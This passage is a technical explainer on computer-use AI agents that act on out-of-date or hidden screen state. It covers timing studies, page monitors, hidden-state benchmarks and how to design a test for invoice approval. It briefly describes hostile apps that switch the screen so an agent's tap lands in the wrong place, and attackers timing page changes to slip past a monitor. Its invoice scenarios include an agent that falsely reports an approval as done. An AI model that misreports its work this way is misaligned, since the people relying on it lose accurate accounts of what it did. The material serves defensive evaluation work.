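Ordinary events often cause the change. On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues saw an advertisement load late and partly cover the area an agent was about to click. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Android agent that is about to send a message when a call comes in, so its tap answers the phone. The paper also shows that a hostile app can switch the screen on purpose. In its tests, this attack redirected single taps every time.

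### Stale or aliased

Case D can be a problem of aliasing, staleness or both.

| Colleague changes the amount | Window refreshes? | Screenshot shows | Problem | Would a new screenshot help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screenshot | Yes | 9,200 euros | None | Not needed |
| Before the screenshot | No | 7,200 euros | Aliasing | No |
| After the screenshot | Yes | 7,200 euros | Staleness | Yes |
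| After the screenshot | No | 7,200 euros | Both | No |

If the application's state changes after the screenshot and the window doesn't refresh, the agent's screenshot is out of date, but a new one would look exactly the same. Taking screenshots faster therefore doesn't help.

For records that change slowly, how long the page has been open usually matters more than the gap between the screenshot and the click. Suppose colleagues change a given invoice at random about once per eight-hour day. The chance of a change during a 6.5-second gap is about 0.02%. If the agent opened the page ten minutes ago and it never refreshes, the chance that the invoice on screen is already out of date is about 2%. For a share price that changes every few seconds, the gap alone is enough to make most screenshots out of date by the time of the click.

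### How long the gap lasts

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the gap between screenshot and click on ten OSWorld tasks involving files, a terminal and a browser. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in an Ubuntu virtual machine. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The average is rough because it comes from only ten tasks, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 4 to 9 seconds.

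Newer models haven't clearly shortened the gap. *UI-Mate* (2026) profiled an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model that its developers had tuned for speed. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) compared agents with people in games, and *LOLPlay* (2026) timed models playing League of Legends. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave a fast open model the much simpler job of pressing whichever of three keys a prompt asked for.

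| Study | What the researchers timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Xu | Screenshot to click on a desktop | 6.51 s (mean) |
| Qian and colleagues | Screenshot to tap, six Android agents | 4.18–15.43 s |
| *UI-Mate* | One full step | 3.03 s (median) |
| *LOLPlay* | One request to GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 7.47 s (mean) |
| *LOLPlay* | One request to GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 16.67 s (mean) |
| *Realtime-Bench* | Time between an agent's actions in games | 2.9–11.1 s |
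| *Realtime-Bench* | Time between a person's actions in games | 0.87 s |
| Dong and colleagues | Reaction to a prompt with one keypress | 0.57–0.73 s (median) |

The table shows that the choice of model and reasoning effort can affect speed more than the model's age does. It doesn't show a trend, because the studies timed different things. Sub-second reactions are possible, but so far only on tasks much simpler than approving an invoice.

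When an agent plans several actions at once, the later ones are based on an older screenshot. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra at low effort took 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task and carried out about 19 actions in 5.9 batches, or roughly 15 seconds and three actions per batch. Developers have a good reason to accept older screenshots, since batching saves time. Limiting Astra to one action per response at its highest effort setting left its score unchanged but raised the average task time from 127 to 183 seconds.

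A screenshot can also come too early. Aggarwal and colleagues built a fast system that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action, compared with two to three seconds in standard setups. When one agent opened a Save As window, the screenshot arrived before the window appeared, and the agent asked for another 5.8 seconds later. Tasks took 99.0 seconds on average with the fast system, about ten seconds longer than with the slow one.

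Qian and colleagues point out that some agents' safety procedures also give the screen more time to change, because they force the model to reason for longer before it acts.

### Comparing the screen just before the click

Xu also built a check that takes a new screenshot immediately before each click and compares it with the one the model used. The check cancels the click in any of these cases:

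- The square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click looks different. The check measures this with a standard similarity score and requires at least 0.92 out of 1.
- More than 0.2% of the pixels on the rest of the screen have changed noticeably.
- A new window has opened with a word such as "alert" or "security" in its title.

The whole procedure takes less than a tenth of a second. Xu tested it with hostile software that made changes between the screenshot and the click. In 180 trials, something new visibly covered the button or appeared elsewhere on the screen, and the check cancelled the click every time. The two pixel comparisons would have been enough to do this without the list of windows. In another 45 trials, the software changed what the page would do with the click without changing how the page looked. The check cancelled only one of those clicks, because an unrelated animation triggered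 it.

All the visible alterations were large. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, 0.2% is about 4,100 pixels, or a 64-by-64-pixel square. Changing the amount on an invoice from 7,200 to 9,200 euros alters only one digit, which affects far fewer pixels. The check would miss this change unless the amount was close to the button, and even then one digit might not lower the similarity score enough. So although the check is good at detecting unexpected windows, it is poor at detecting changed numbers.

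Xu also ran 30 trials without any attack and saw no false alarms, but this is weak evidence. A check that wrongly cancelled nearly 10% of clicks would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 30 trials, and at 10% an agent would finish 20 clicks without a false alarm only 12% of the time. Xu also ran the trials on the same kind of clean Ubuntu desktop used to set the thresholds, whereas an office computer has chat messages, calendar reminders and perhaps a video playing. One of the hostile banners in the test measured 380 by 90 pixels, roughly the size of an ordinary notification, and the check cannot distinguish it from a colleague's message.

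A less sensitive comparison should cause fewer false alarms. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compares the arrangement of windows instead of their pixels. Before clicking at a set of coordinates, the system checks that the same windows are still open in the same order, with the same one active. If not, it blocks the click and sends the model a new screenshot. This check ignores flickering advertisements, but it also misses changes within a window, such as a new amount.

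### Ten agents on pages that change

Jiang and colleagues studied the same problem in web browsers. Their benchmark, DynWeb (March 2026), has nine test pages they built and five real websites. They divide the changes into three types.

| Type | Built cases | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 | A carousel replaces advertisement A with B in the same place | Open A |
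| Data | 4 | A ticket goes from $500 to $700 | Buy only at $600 or less |
| Expiry | 2 | A one-time password runs out | Submit it in time |

Among the real sites, eBay and Amazon also rotate promotions, Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap update prices live, and several people edit a Google Sheets document at once.

All ten agents failed every data and expiry case. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use passed every layout case, and the other seven agents failed them all. In total, the changes caused failures in 125 of the 140 agent-case combinations.

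The three agents that passed the layout cases act on named elements instead of points on the screen, so they still click advertisement A after the carousel moves. If A has disappeared, the action usually fails instead of clicking B. This resembles the file-system remedy of keeping a handle to the file itself. How an agent acts matters more here than what it sees. Midscene, another agent in the test, reads the page structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

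Identifying elements by name doesn't help when the ticket price rises, because the Buy button is the same even though the agent's reason for clicking it is gone. The login button also stays the same when a one-time code expires, but the server rejects the code. An agent that always thinks for longer than the code stays valid can get stuck in a loop, requesting new codes and submitting each one too late.

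Relying on names can also mislead an agent if the page's structure is out of date. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on pages where the structure contradicted the picture. The model followed the structure in 11% of cases when it acted by coordinates and in 98% when it named its target by a text label. The structure is usually right in ordinary use, so names are still the better default.

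These failures don't show how often agents go wrong in normal browsing, because the researchers timed the built pages to change while the agents were thinking. Some of the real cases are also very strict. On Yahoo Finance, an agent fails if Apple's share price moves before the agent reports it, and a person reading the number aloud would often fail too.

### A monitor inside the page

Jiang and colleagues then built a monitor that watches the page while the model thinks. It uses two standard browser features. MutationObserver records changes to the DOM, and ResizeObserver records changes in the size of visible elements. The procedure has five steps:

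1. When the agent observes the page, the monitor attaches both observers.
2. While the model plans, the observers add every relevant change to a list.
3. Just before the action, the monitor reads the list.
4. If the list is empty, the agent carries out the action.
5. If the list contains anything at all, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user.

To reduce false alarms, the monitor ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour. It records elements that appear or disappear, changes in text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled.

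The researchers added the monitor to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran all 14 cases ten times each. Without the monitor, the page changes led to wrong actions in every case. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no difference, presumably because it doesn't give the model a newer screenshot. With the monitor, the agent took no wrong actions in all 140 runs. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle.

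This is an impressive result, but the researchers counted wrong actions, not finished tasks. Stopping is right when the ticket costs $700, but an agent that stops because its password has expired still isn't logged in. On a page where the price changes every few seconds, an agent that needs ten seconds to plan would rarely get to act.

### What to do after the agent stops

Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other moving parts can set off their monitor. If a page has one such change every 30 seconds on average and the agent takes 6.5 seconds per action, the monitor would stop the agent about four times in a 20-action task. Asking a person to check the screen each time would make the agent much less useful.

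The agent could look at the page again by itself and make a new decision. Chen and Wang (2026) tested how well this works in *One Step, Four Clocks*. They first gave Qwen3.8-27B simple timed tasks under three conditions. In the first, the screen waited for the model. In the second, the screen kept moving but the program still accepted the original answer. In the third, the screen kept moving and the answer had to fit the current screen. When the task was to click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second, the model succeeded every time in the first two conditions and never in the third, even though its clicks arrived before the deadline.

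They then compared three responses to a change on the screen. The agent could keep its original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or keep the plan and update only the click position or the code it was about to type.

| What changes | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
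| Balloon jumps once and stops | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Login code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Running the model again added up to 6.1 seconds, and the balloon kept drifting from its new position during that time. At 2 pixels per second, the delay meant that a click that had been certain to succeed was certain to fail. Office software behaves more like the balloon that jumps once and then stays still, so looking again should work for most business tasks. With this approach, the agent needs about 1.2 attempts per action on a page that changes every 30 seconds, but nearly nine on a page that changes every 3 seconds.

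Updating only the detail takes about a thousandth of a second, but it works only if the plan is still right. Chen and Wang note that it can't help when a trading signal reverses, because the agent then needs a different action. The same problem arises with the invoice in case D, where an updater would find the Approve button in the same place, click it and approve 9,200 euros.

Dong and colleagues have the model prepare its responses before the screen changes, each with a condition for using it. When the change comes, the system only has to pick the response that fits, and it discards any choice that comes too late. When the time limit for pressing the right key was 0.65 seconds, this method raised successes from 21 to 33 out of 42, with no wrong keys. For an invoice, the equivalent would be an instruction to approve only if the amount is still 7,200 euros. The method works when the model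 can list the possible changes in advance.

### Changes that neither check catches

The desktop check and the page monitor cover different kinds of change.

| Change during the gap | Xu's desktop check | Jiang and colleagues' page monitor |
|---|---|---|
| A window from another program covers the button | Detects it | Misses it |
| The page displays a new price | Probably misses it | Detects it |
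| The page's behaviour changes but its appearance doesn't | Misses it | May detect it |
| The server's record changes but the page doesn't refresh | Misses it | Misses it |

Running both would add less than 0.15 seconds in total. But the monitor also misses what a page paints on a canvas and changes in embedded frames from other sites, though it covers frames from the same site. Online shops often embed their payment forms from another company, so the monitor would miss changes in those forms.

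Sometimes the only evidence of a change is a short message, such as "Amount updated", that appears and disappears between two screenshots. Li and Shi (2026) report in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* that agents typically take a screenshot every three to five seconds and see nothing in between. Their method samples the screen about three times a second and sends changed frames to the model. This makes the agent more likely to see such a message, but it doesn't help if the program never displays one.

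In the last row of the table, the pixels and the DOM are the same and the monitor's list is empty, so the agent's computer detects no change and the click goes ahead. The page monitor removes most of the danger when a program updates its windows promptly, but it doesn't help when the update is late.

Even when a page updates promptly, a short gap remains between the monitor's final check and the click, which Jiang and colleagues measured at about 0.13 seconds. If harmless changes occur every 30 seconds on average, the chance that one falls in this gap is about 0.4%, compared with 19% for a gap of 6.5 seconds.

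An attacker might try to time a page change to fall within the remaining gap. If the planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds, the attacker's best chance is w / (b − a). With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, this is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice, the researchers succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts when they always changed the page at the same moment, and in 3 of 1,000 when they chose the moment at random. Real planning times don't stay within fixed limits, which makes the gap harder to hit.

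Closing the gap completely would require checking and clicking in a single step, as in the second file-system remedy. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that found only two papers on this type of bug, describes one attempt to close the gap for agents that use tools instead of a screen. Researchers merged tools that check with tools that act, rewrote prompts, and monitored for changes. With these changes, the share of runs with the bug fell from 12% to 8%.

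Jiang and colleagues propose two new browser features. A browser could briefly freeze part of a page while the agent acts, or it could accept a click only if a condition holds, such as the same button still being in the same place. Either would close the remaining 0.13-second gap. But the browser can test a condition only against the page it has loaded. If the page still shows 7,200 euros when the amount in the server's record is 9,200, the condition holds and the click goes through, unless the server compares the two amounts.

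## Testing whether an agent copes with hidden state

Most tests give an agent a task and check the result at the end. If the agent approves an invoice correctly, the result doesn't show whether it checked the account's approval limit first or just clicked Approve on an account that happened to have no limit. To find out, a tester has to change the limit, keep the screen the same and run the agent again.

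### Strict pairs

A strict pair consists of two test runs with the same observation and the same next action, but different hidden state and different correct results. For example, cases A and B can form a strict pair in which the same click approves the invoice in one run and sends it to a manager in the other. The screens have to match because a model could otherwise pass by noticing the difference between them, and the actions have to match because different actions would be expected to produce different results.

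*The GUI Is Not the State* introduces StateAliasBench, a set of 800 strict pairs in real Android apps, with 200 in each of the four families. The researchers wrote 25 templates, each describing two histories that end on the same screen, and filled them in with different files, texts, songs and times.

| Family | Templates | Example of a hidden difference | Shared next action | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
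| Files | 9 | One run confirmed moving a file, the other cancelled | Search for the file in its new folder | The file appears, or it doesn't |
| Clipboard | 5 | The runs copied different texts | Paste into a blank note | Different texts appear |
| Ordered lists | 5 | The runs queued the same songs in different orders | Open the queue | Different orders appear |
| Timers | 6 | The runs started equally long timers at different times | Wait, then open the notifications | The timer has gone off, or it hasn't |

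The researchers recorded the hidden state from the apps and the operating system instead of inferring it from screenshots. They kept a pair only if both runs reached a stable screen and the shared action then produced the two expected results.

The researchers used the pairs to test two world models, Code2World-8B and gWorld-8B, which predict the next screen by writing code for it. They did not retrain either model. A program renders the code and checks whether the visible part shows the right result. A model gets credit for a pair only if both predictions are right.

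| What the world model received | Files | Clipboard | Ordered lists | Timers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Screen and raw history | 2 / 14 | 51 / 46 | 0 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 15 |
| Screen and true state | 85 / 93 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 84.5 | 95 / 100 | 91 / 94 |
| Screen and state recovered from history | 80 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 71.5 / 68 | 81 / 86.5 | 79 / 81 |

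*Percentage of pairs correct, Code2World-8B / gWorld-8B.*

The zeros in the first row follow from the design of the test. Both runs in a pair give the model identical input, so it can't reliably get both right. A model that guessed at random between the two correct results would pass only a quarter of the pairs. The zeros show that the pairs match, but they are weak evidence of how good the models are.

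The raw-history scores are more informative, because the complete history contained the evidence that separates the two runs. Both models passed about half the clipboard pairs and very few of the others. One likely reason is that copied text appears word for word in the history, while a model has to work out the order of a queue or the time left on a timer from several steps. Adding the history sometimes made predictions worse. Code2World got 29% of its individual file predictions right from the screen alone and 12% with the history. Both are fairly small models built to work from a single screen, so their scores don't show that a large agent model would use its history this badly.

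The researchers trained another small model to read the history and write down the hidden fact, such as the text on the clipboard. A fixed program then used that fact to work out the consequence of the next action and passed it to the world model. This raised the pair scores to about 80%.

The recovery model had help that an agent at work would not have. Its instructions named the kind of state to look for, and it had trained on 2,538 examples of the same four kinds. The fixed program also did part of the prediction. The 80% therefore measures how well the recovery model reads a history when it has been told what to look for, and how well the world model draws a result that it has largely been given. The recovery model also did worse on different apps than on longer histories, getting the state exactly right in 80% of cases when the researchers changed the app and 85% when they lengthened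 the history.

### Two or three more tasks out of 116

The researchers also tested whether recovered state helps an agent finish ordinary tasks. They ran two agents on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps, and let them use Code2World to predict what their actions would do.

| Agent | Alone | With the world model | With the world model and recovered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65 tasks | 68 tasks | 70 tasks |
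| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48 tasks | 52 tasks | 55 tasks |

With recovered state, GPT-5.4 completed two more tasks and Qwen completed three more. The paper also reports these as relative gains of 66% and 75%, by dividing them by the gain from the world model alone, which was only three or four tasks. For Qwen, three tasks went from failure to success and none went from success to failure. If the extra information were equally likely to help or hurt, all three changes would still go in the same direction one time in four.

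One would expect a small gain on AndroidWorld, since it isn't designed around hidden state and many of its tasks don't depend on it. The gain is encouraging but too small to show whether the method helps in practice.

StateAliasBench has two larger gaps. It covers only Android apps, so it gives no direct evidence about desktop software, and none of its four families involves permissions or logins. The second gap matters because the hidden state in all four families leaves evidence in the agent's own history, while an approval limit may leave none.

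### Putting screenshots in order

To recover hidden state from its history, an agent first has to understand how one screen led to the next. Pillai and colleagues tested this in July 2026 with Desktop-Delta Bench. They recorded people doing office work on a Linux desktop and gave models three shuffled screenshots from a recording. The models had to put them back in order, for example by recognizing that a document was first empty, then edited, then saved and closed.

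In 105 of the 463 puzzles, one of the three screenshots was a decoy from a different recording, and the model had to pick it out and order the other two. The researchers didn't reveal which puzzles contained a decoy, so each puzzle had 12 possible answers and a random guess would be right about 8% of the time. The best scores were 65.1% on the puzzles without a decoy and 65.7% on those with one.

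Models often mistakenly copied the order in which they received the screenshots. Giving them the original task improved their detection of decoys by 6.9 percentage points but lowered their score on ordinary puzzles by 2.2 points. An agent that confuses an old screenshot with a new one could decide that an invoice is still unapproved and click again.

Another 1,550 items show the screen before and after a single action, and the model has to name the action. The researchers used the F1 score, which penalizes missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for perfect answers. The best score was 0.96 for clicks but only 0.76 for drags. A model that fails to recognize a drag may not detect that a file has moved to another folder.

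The puzzles still don't test hidden state directly. Human reviewers discarded any set of screenshots that didn't support exactly one order, so every remaining puzzle has visible evidence for its answer. Solving them all doesn't show that a model can infer hidden state, such as an account's approval limit. A low score is more informative, because a model that misreads visible changes will probably also struggle to use them to infer hidden ones.

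### Longer tasks with missing information

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) comes closer to ordinary office work. Its 108 tasks use desktop programs and 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. The researchers host these websites themselves, so they can set up the server's records before a run and inspect them afterwards.

The researchers used ten kinds of label to describe the tasks. They labeled 43 tasks *implicit-state inference*, meaning that the instructions leave out some information, and ten *dynamic environment*, meaning that something changes during the work. In one task with both features, the agent has to file an expense claim, find missing employee details in an old report, and revise the claim if a new email arrives.

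The implicit-state label is broader than hidden state in the sense used here. It includes missing information, such as an employee number in an old report, that doesn't make the same click do different things. The dynamic-environment label is closer to pending changes, but it has only ten tasks, so each one changes the score by ten percentage points. None of the ten labels covers permissions or logins.

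In the launch tests, both labels were among the four lowest-scoring. Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports a strict score and a partial score. Epoch AI explains that the strict score counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. If these were weighted equally, an agent that got only the amount on an invoice wrong would earn a partial score of 96% and a strict score of zero. The strict score is the better guide when missing one hidden fact can make the whole result wrong.

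Scores have risen quickly since the launch in June 2026. These are the launch result and some of the highest later ones on the leaderboard kept by Steel:

| System | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, at launch | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The runs are not directly comparable, because Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading for Fable's run, and Astra's score comes from a subset of tasks that work offline. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in OpenAI's comparison and 62.7% on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*, but that three-point difference is small next to the improvement since June.

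These overall scores don't show how much of the improvement came from handling hidden state better. *StateAct* (2026) reports implicit-state tasks separately. Its agent, which reads files and databases instead of the screen, completed 13 of the 43.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can also fail a task that it has completed before. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on 36%, so on about 42% it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

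Researchers call the first kind of score pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of runs. To estimate pass^k for one task from n runs with c successes, they calculate

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

which is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, there are 56 all-successful groups of three out of 120, so its pass^3 is about 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

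Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single runs and had a pass^3 of 61.2%. If it had a 70.2% chance of success on every task, its pass^3 would be only 35%. So it tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly and completes most of the others reliably.

An agent can fail repeatedly for reasons other than hidden state. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote unclear instructions to spell out what the scoring program required, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude's pass^3 from 61% to 56%.

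Small hidden differences can add up over a long task. Suppose that at each step there is a 2% chance that the software isn't in the state the agent assumes, that the agent doesn't notice, and that the mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 20 of them is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

or about 67%. An agent that looks nearly perfect one step at a time would therefore fail a third of its 20-step tasks. Lowering the chance to 0.5% per step would raise success to about 90%.

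The assumption of independence is reasonable for pages that change at random moments but wrong for permissions. If 2% of accounts have a low approval limit, an agent that approves 20 large invoices in one of those accounts will get all 20 wrong, while the other 98% will not have this problem. A developer can discover random page changes by repeating the task, but has to switch accounts to discover the approval limit.

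### Why restarting from the same image isn't enough

Testers often restore a saved image of the whole machine, including its files, settings and browser data, before each run so that one run doesn't affect the next. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues likewise treated the starting state as part of the task and kept it fixed in their baseline runs. Their altered environments changed the computer's appearance but not what an action would do.

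But identical restarts also remove the variation that a test of hidden state needs. If the image contains a login for an account without an approval limit, all ten runs repeat case A. An agent that always clicks Approve passes every run, and more runs would not expose the problem. If one employee in five has a 5,000-euro limit, the same agent will give those employees a false report whenever it handles an invoice above that limit.

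Logins cause a different problem because the image restores the browser's cookie but not the server's session record. If a tester saves the image on Monday and the server ends sessions after 24 hours, every run from Wednesday on will start with an expired login, and the agent will appear to have gotten worse. The usual fix is a script that logs in before each run, but then the test no longer measures how the agent handles expired logins.

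Saved images are still useful, but it is important to vary the hidden state on purpose. A tester can make several images, each with a different role or session, and restore the server's records to match.

### Changing a record while the agent works

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) used the reverse of a strict pair, making the same hidden change in every run and varying what the agent saw.

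In their main test, an agent books an appointment at a clinic. It first opens a page with the location of a session, and the server then changes that location without announcing it. The agent can reopen the original page at any time. The researchers compared three versions of the final review page, using Claude Opus 5:

| What the review page adds | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 16 |
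| A reminder to check the location, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The current location | 15 of 16 |

The reminder hardly helped, although the correct information was one click away. Showing the new location did help, and the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for all the comparisons in the paper.

In a second test, the agent had to approve insurance claims for either the claim minus the deductible or the policy's current limit, whichever was smaller. The limit changed after the agent had seen it. Opus 5 checked the policy again on its own and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right without help and nine of ten when the review page displayed the current policy, though this gain was no longer significant after the correction.

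Opus 5 missed the change every time in one workflow and caught it every time in another. The workflows differ in several ways, so the results don't show why, but passing on insurance claims doesn't guarantee passing on bookings. The samples are also small and come from one artificial workplace. A company should test the workflow it plans to automate instead of relying on a general score.

### When the score itself is wrong

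A test of hidden state also needs a scoring program that recognizes the correct result. Dong, Ma and colleagues checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, July 2026). In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, but the scoring program rejected its solution. In the other seven the task was impossible, for example because it required reading the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

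The error rate varied with the method of scoring.

| Benchmark | What the scoring program checks | Wrong failure verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page content | 5 of 23 |
| AssistantBench | Answers from the open web | 5 of 23 |
| OSWorld | The final state of the machine and its programs | 10 of 57 |
| VisualWebArena | Answers, web addresses, page content and images | 3 of 23 |
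| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow | 0 of 24 |

WorkArena's result only weakly supports scoring the server's records, because finding no errors in 24 runs is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 12%. OSWorld's checks also inspect the state of the software, but they rejected eight valid solutions because they didn't allow for other ways of doing the task. On the 104 runs that both human groups and both AI judges reviewed, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 8% to 20%.

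The most common problem, found in 36 of the 122 genuine failures, was that the agent repeated an action although nothing changed. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept displaying "No Results". The same pattern could occur if Windows blocked the agent's clicks or its login had expired. The audit has no separate categories for these causes, so we can't tell from these 36 runs how many failures came from hidden state.

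Dong, Ma and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit doesn't show how often benchmarks pass an agent that should have failed. False passes matter more in a test of hidden state, because the wrong result often looks normal on the screen. *Veritas* (2026) checked six benchmarks for both false passes and false failures, and found that scoring programs were more often too lenient than too strict. In one benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the scoring for 27 of 82 tasks either accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. For instance, a program that scored lists of genes didn't penalize extra genes.

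An invoice test could easily have the same flaw. A scoring program that checks for a "Thank you" page might pass an agent in cases A, B and D. One that checks only whether the server lists the invoice as approved would correctly reject case B but still pass an agent that approved 9,200 euros in case D.

### A test for the invoice

A developer can turn the four invoice cases into a test. The test needs a copy of the accounting program with invented invoices and a server that the developer can reset. Case A is the baseline, and each of the other cases changes one hidden fact.

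| Case | Hidden change | Correct server record afterwards | Correct report to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | One approval, for 7,200 euros | The invoice is approved |
| B | The account's role has a 5,000-euro limit | Waiting for a manager, or unchanged | A manager has to approve it |
| C | The server has ended the session | One approval, for 7,200 euros, after a new login | The invoice is approved |
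| D | A colleague's correction to 9,200 euros hasn't reached the window | Not approved | The amount has changed, and the user needs to decide |

The developer then goes through these steps:

1. **Match the screens.** Open the invoice in all four cases and compare exactly what the model will receive, after any cropping or shrinking. This includes the accessibility tree, if the agent uses it, and the record of earlier steps. It is best to change the role of one test account instead of switching to another employee, whose name would appear on the page. The clock should show the same time in every case.
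2. **Control the timing.** In case C, end the session on the server after the invoice has loaded. In case D, save the colleague's correction after the page has loaded and make sure that the page doesn't refresh by itself. Record when the agent received the old amount, because a change that came too early would test something else.
3. **Test the test.** Write a script that handles each case correctly, to prove that every case has a solution. Then write a careless script that always clicks Approve and reports success. It should pass case A and fail the others. Also feed the scoring program some results that are nearly right, such as two approvals of the same invoice.
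4. **Run the agent.** Give it the same instruction in every case, and repeat each case several times in a mixed order. Restore both the machine and the server before every run.
5. **Score the record and the report separately.** Read the amount, the status and the number of approvals from the server, then compare them with what the agent told the user.

The third step follows the approach of Kadu and colleagues, who check the change, the solution and the scoring before any agent runs. They also include a harmless change as a control, which in this test could be a coworker correcting a different invoice. The agent should still approve the original invoice. If it doesn't, either it reacts to changes that don't matter or the test has changed something it shouldn't have.

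The fifth step matters most in case B, where an agent can leave an acceptable record and still falsely report that the invoice is approved. A score based only on the server would miss this error, while one based only on the agent's report could miss the wrong amount in case D.

For Case C, the test designer has to decide in advance whether to give the agent a password. If the agent can log in, it should do so and finish the job. If it can't, the correct result is an unchanged invoice and a request for help, and the scoring program has to count that as correct.

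The developer should pair case A with each of cases B, C and D, and count a pair as passed only if the agent passes both cases. An agent that always clicks Approve and reports success passes case A but fails the rest, so it passes no pairs. An agent that always stops and asks the user is safe in the other cases but fails case A, so it also passes no pairs. An ordinary average would hide the first agent's failures if most of the test invoices were case A.

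A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent passes a case ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 successes in a row to bring that limit down to 1%. Running that many tests makes sense for payments, but probably not for reading a calendar.

Changing one fact at a time shows which kind of hidden state causes trouble, but it misses problems that appear only when several facts change together. Suppose the session has expired and a colleague has also changed the amount. The agent clicks Approve, reaches a login page, logs in and returns to the invoice, which has reloaded and now shows 9,200 euros. An agent that repeats its last click will approve the wrong amount, even if it passed case C by doing that.

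## Finding out the hidden state before acting

An agent can often find information the screen doesn't show before it clicks. It can look elsewhere in the interface, such as the account menu, or run code that reads the files, databases, page structure and server records behind the interface. Code is faster and more exact where it works. It helps less with the invoice, because the relevant facts are on somebody else's server.

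### Probing through the interface

A probe is an action that an agent takes to learn the hidden state. In office software, most probes are ordinary clicks.

| What the agent needs to know | Probe | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The account's approval limit | Open the profile page | The page may not list the limit |
| The current amount | Reload the invoice | Reloading may erase unsaved input |
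| Which company's account is active | Open the account menu | Another tab may switch the account afterwards |
| Whether the login still works | Reload a page that requires a login | The login may expire before the click |
| Whether a payment is still waiting | Open the job queue | The list may lag behind the server |

A probe can have side effects. Reloading a page usually resets the site's inactivity timer, which is helpful, but opening a colleague's email may mark it as read. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic checker for finished tasks. The checker reads the clipboard last because reading it disturbs the screen.

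Some facts appear only after the agent has acted. Chen and colleagues point out that a tool's state may become visible only after a call to it has succeeded. Sometimes the agent can find out such facts through a harmless trial. In a case from *RecreationWorld* (2026), entering test numbers in a pedometer app revealed how the app converts and saves values. An agent can't test an approval limit this way, because approving a real invoice as a trial would still approve it.

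### When a probe pays

Suppose 20% of invoices exceed the account's limit, and each false report of an approval costs the company 50 euros in late fees. An agent that never checks causes an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10 euros per invoice. Now suppose that opening the profile page costs 3 euros in time and model fees, and catches 90% of the invoices over the limit. The expected total falls to

3 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 4 euros.

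In general, let p be the chance of a bad state, L the loss it causes, c the cost of the probe and d the share of bad states that the probe catches. The probe pays if

p × d × L > c.

Here the left side is 9 euros and the right side is 3, so the probe saves 6 euros per invoice. This assumes the agent avoids the whole loss once it knows about the limit.

| Situation | Expected cost without the probe | With the probe |
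|---|---|---|
| As above | €10.00 | €4.00 |
| Only 5% of invoices exceed the limit | €2.50 | €3.25 |
| Only 5% exceed it, but each mistake costs €500 | €25.00 | €5.50 |
| 20% exceed it, but the probe catches only 30% of them | €10.00 | €10.00 |

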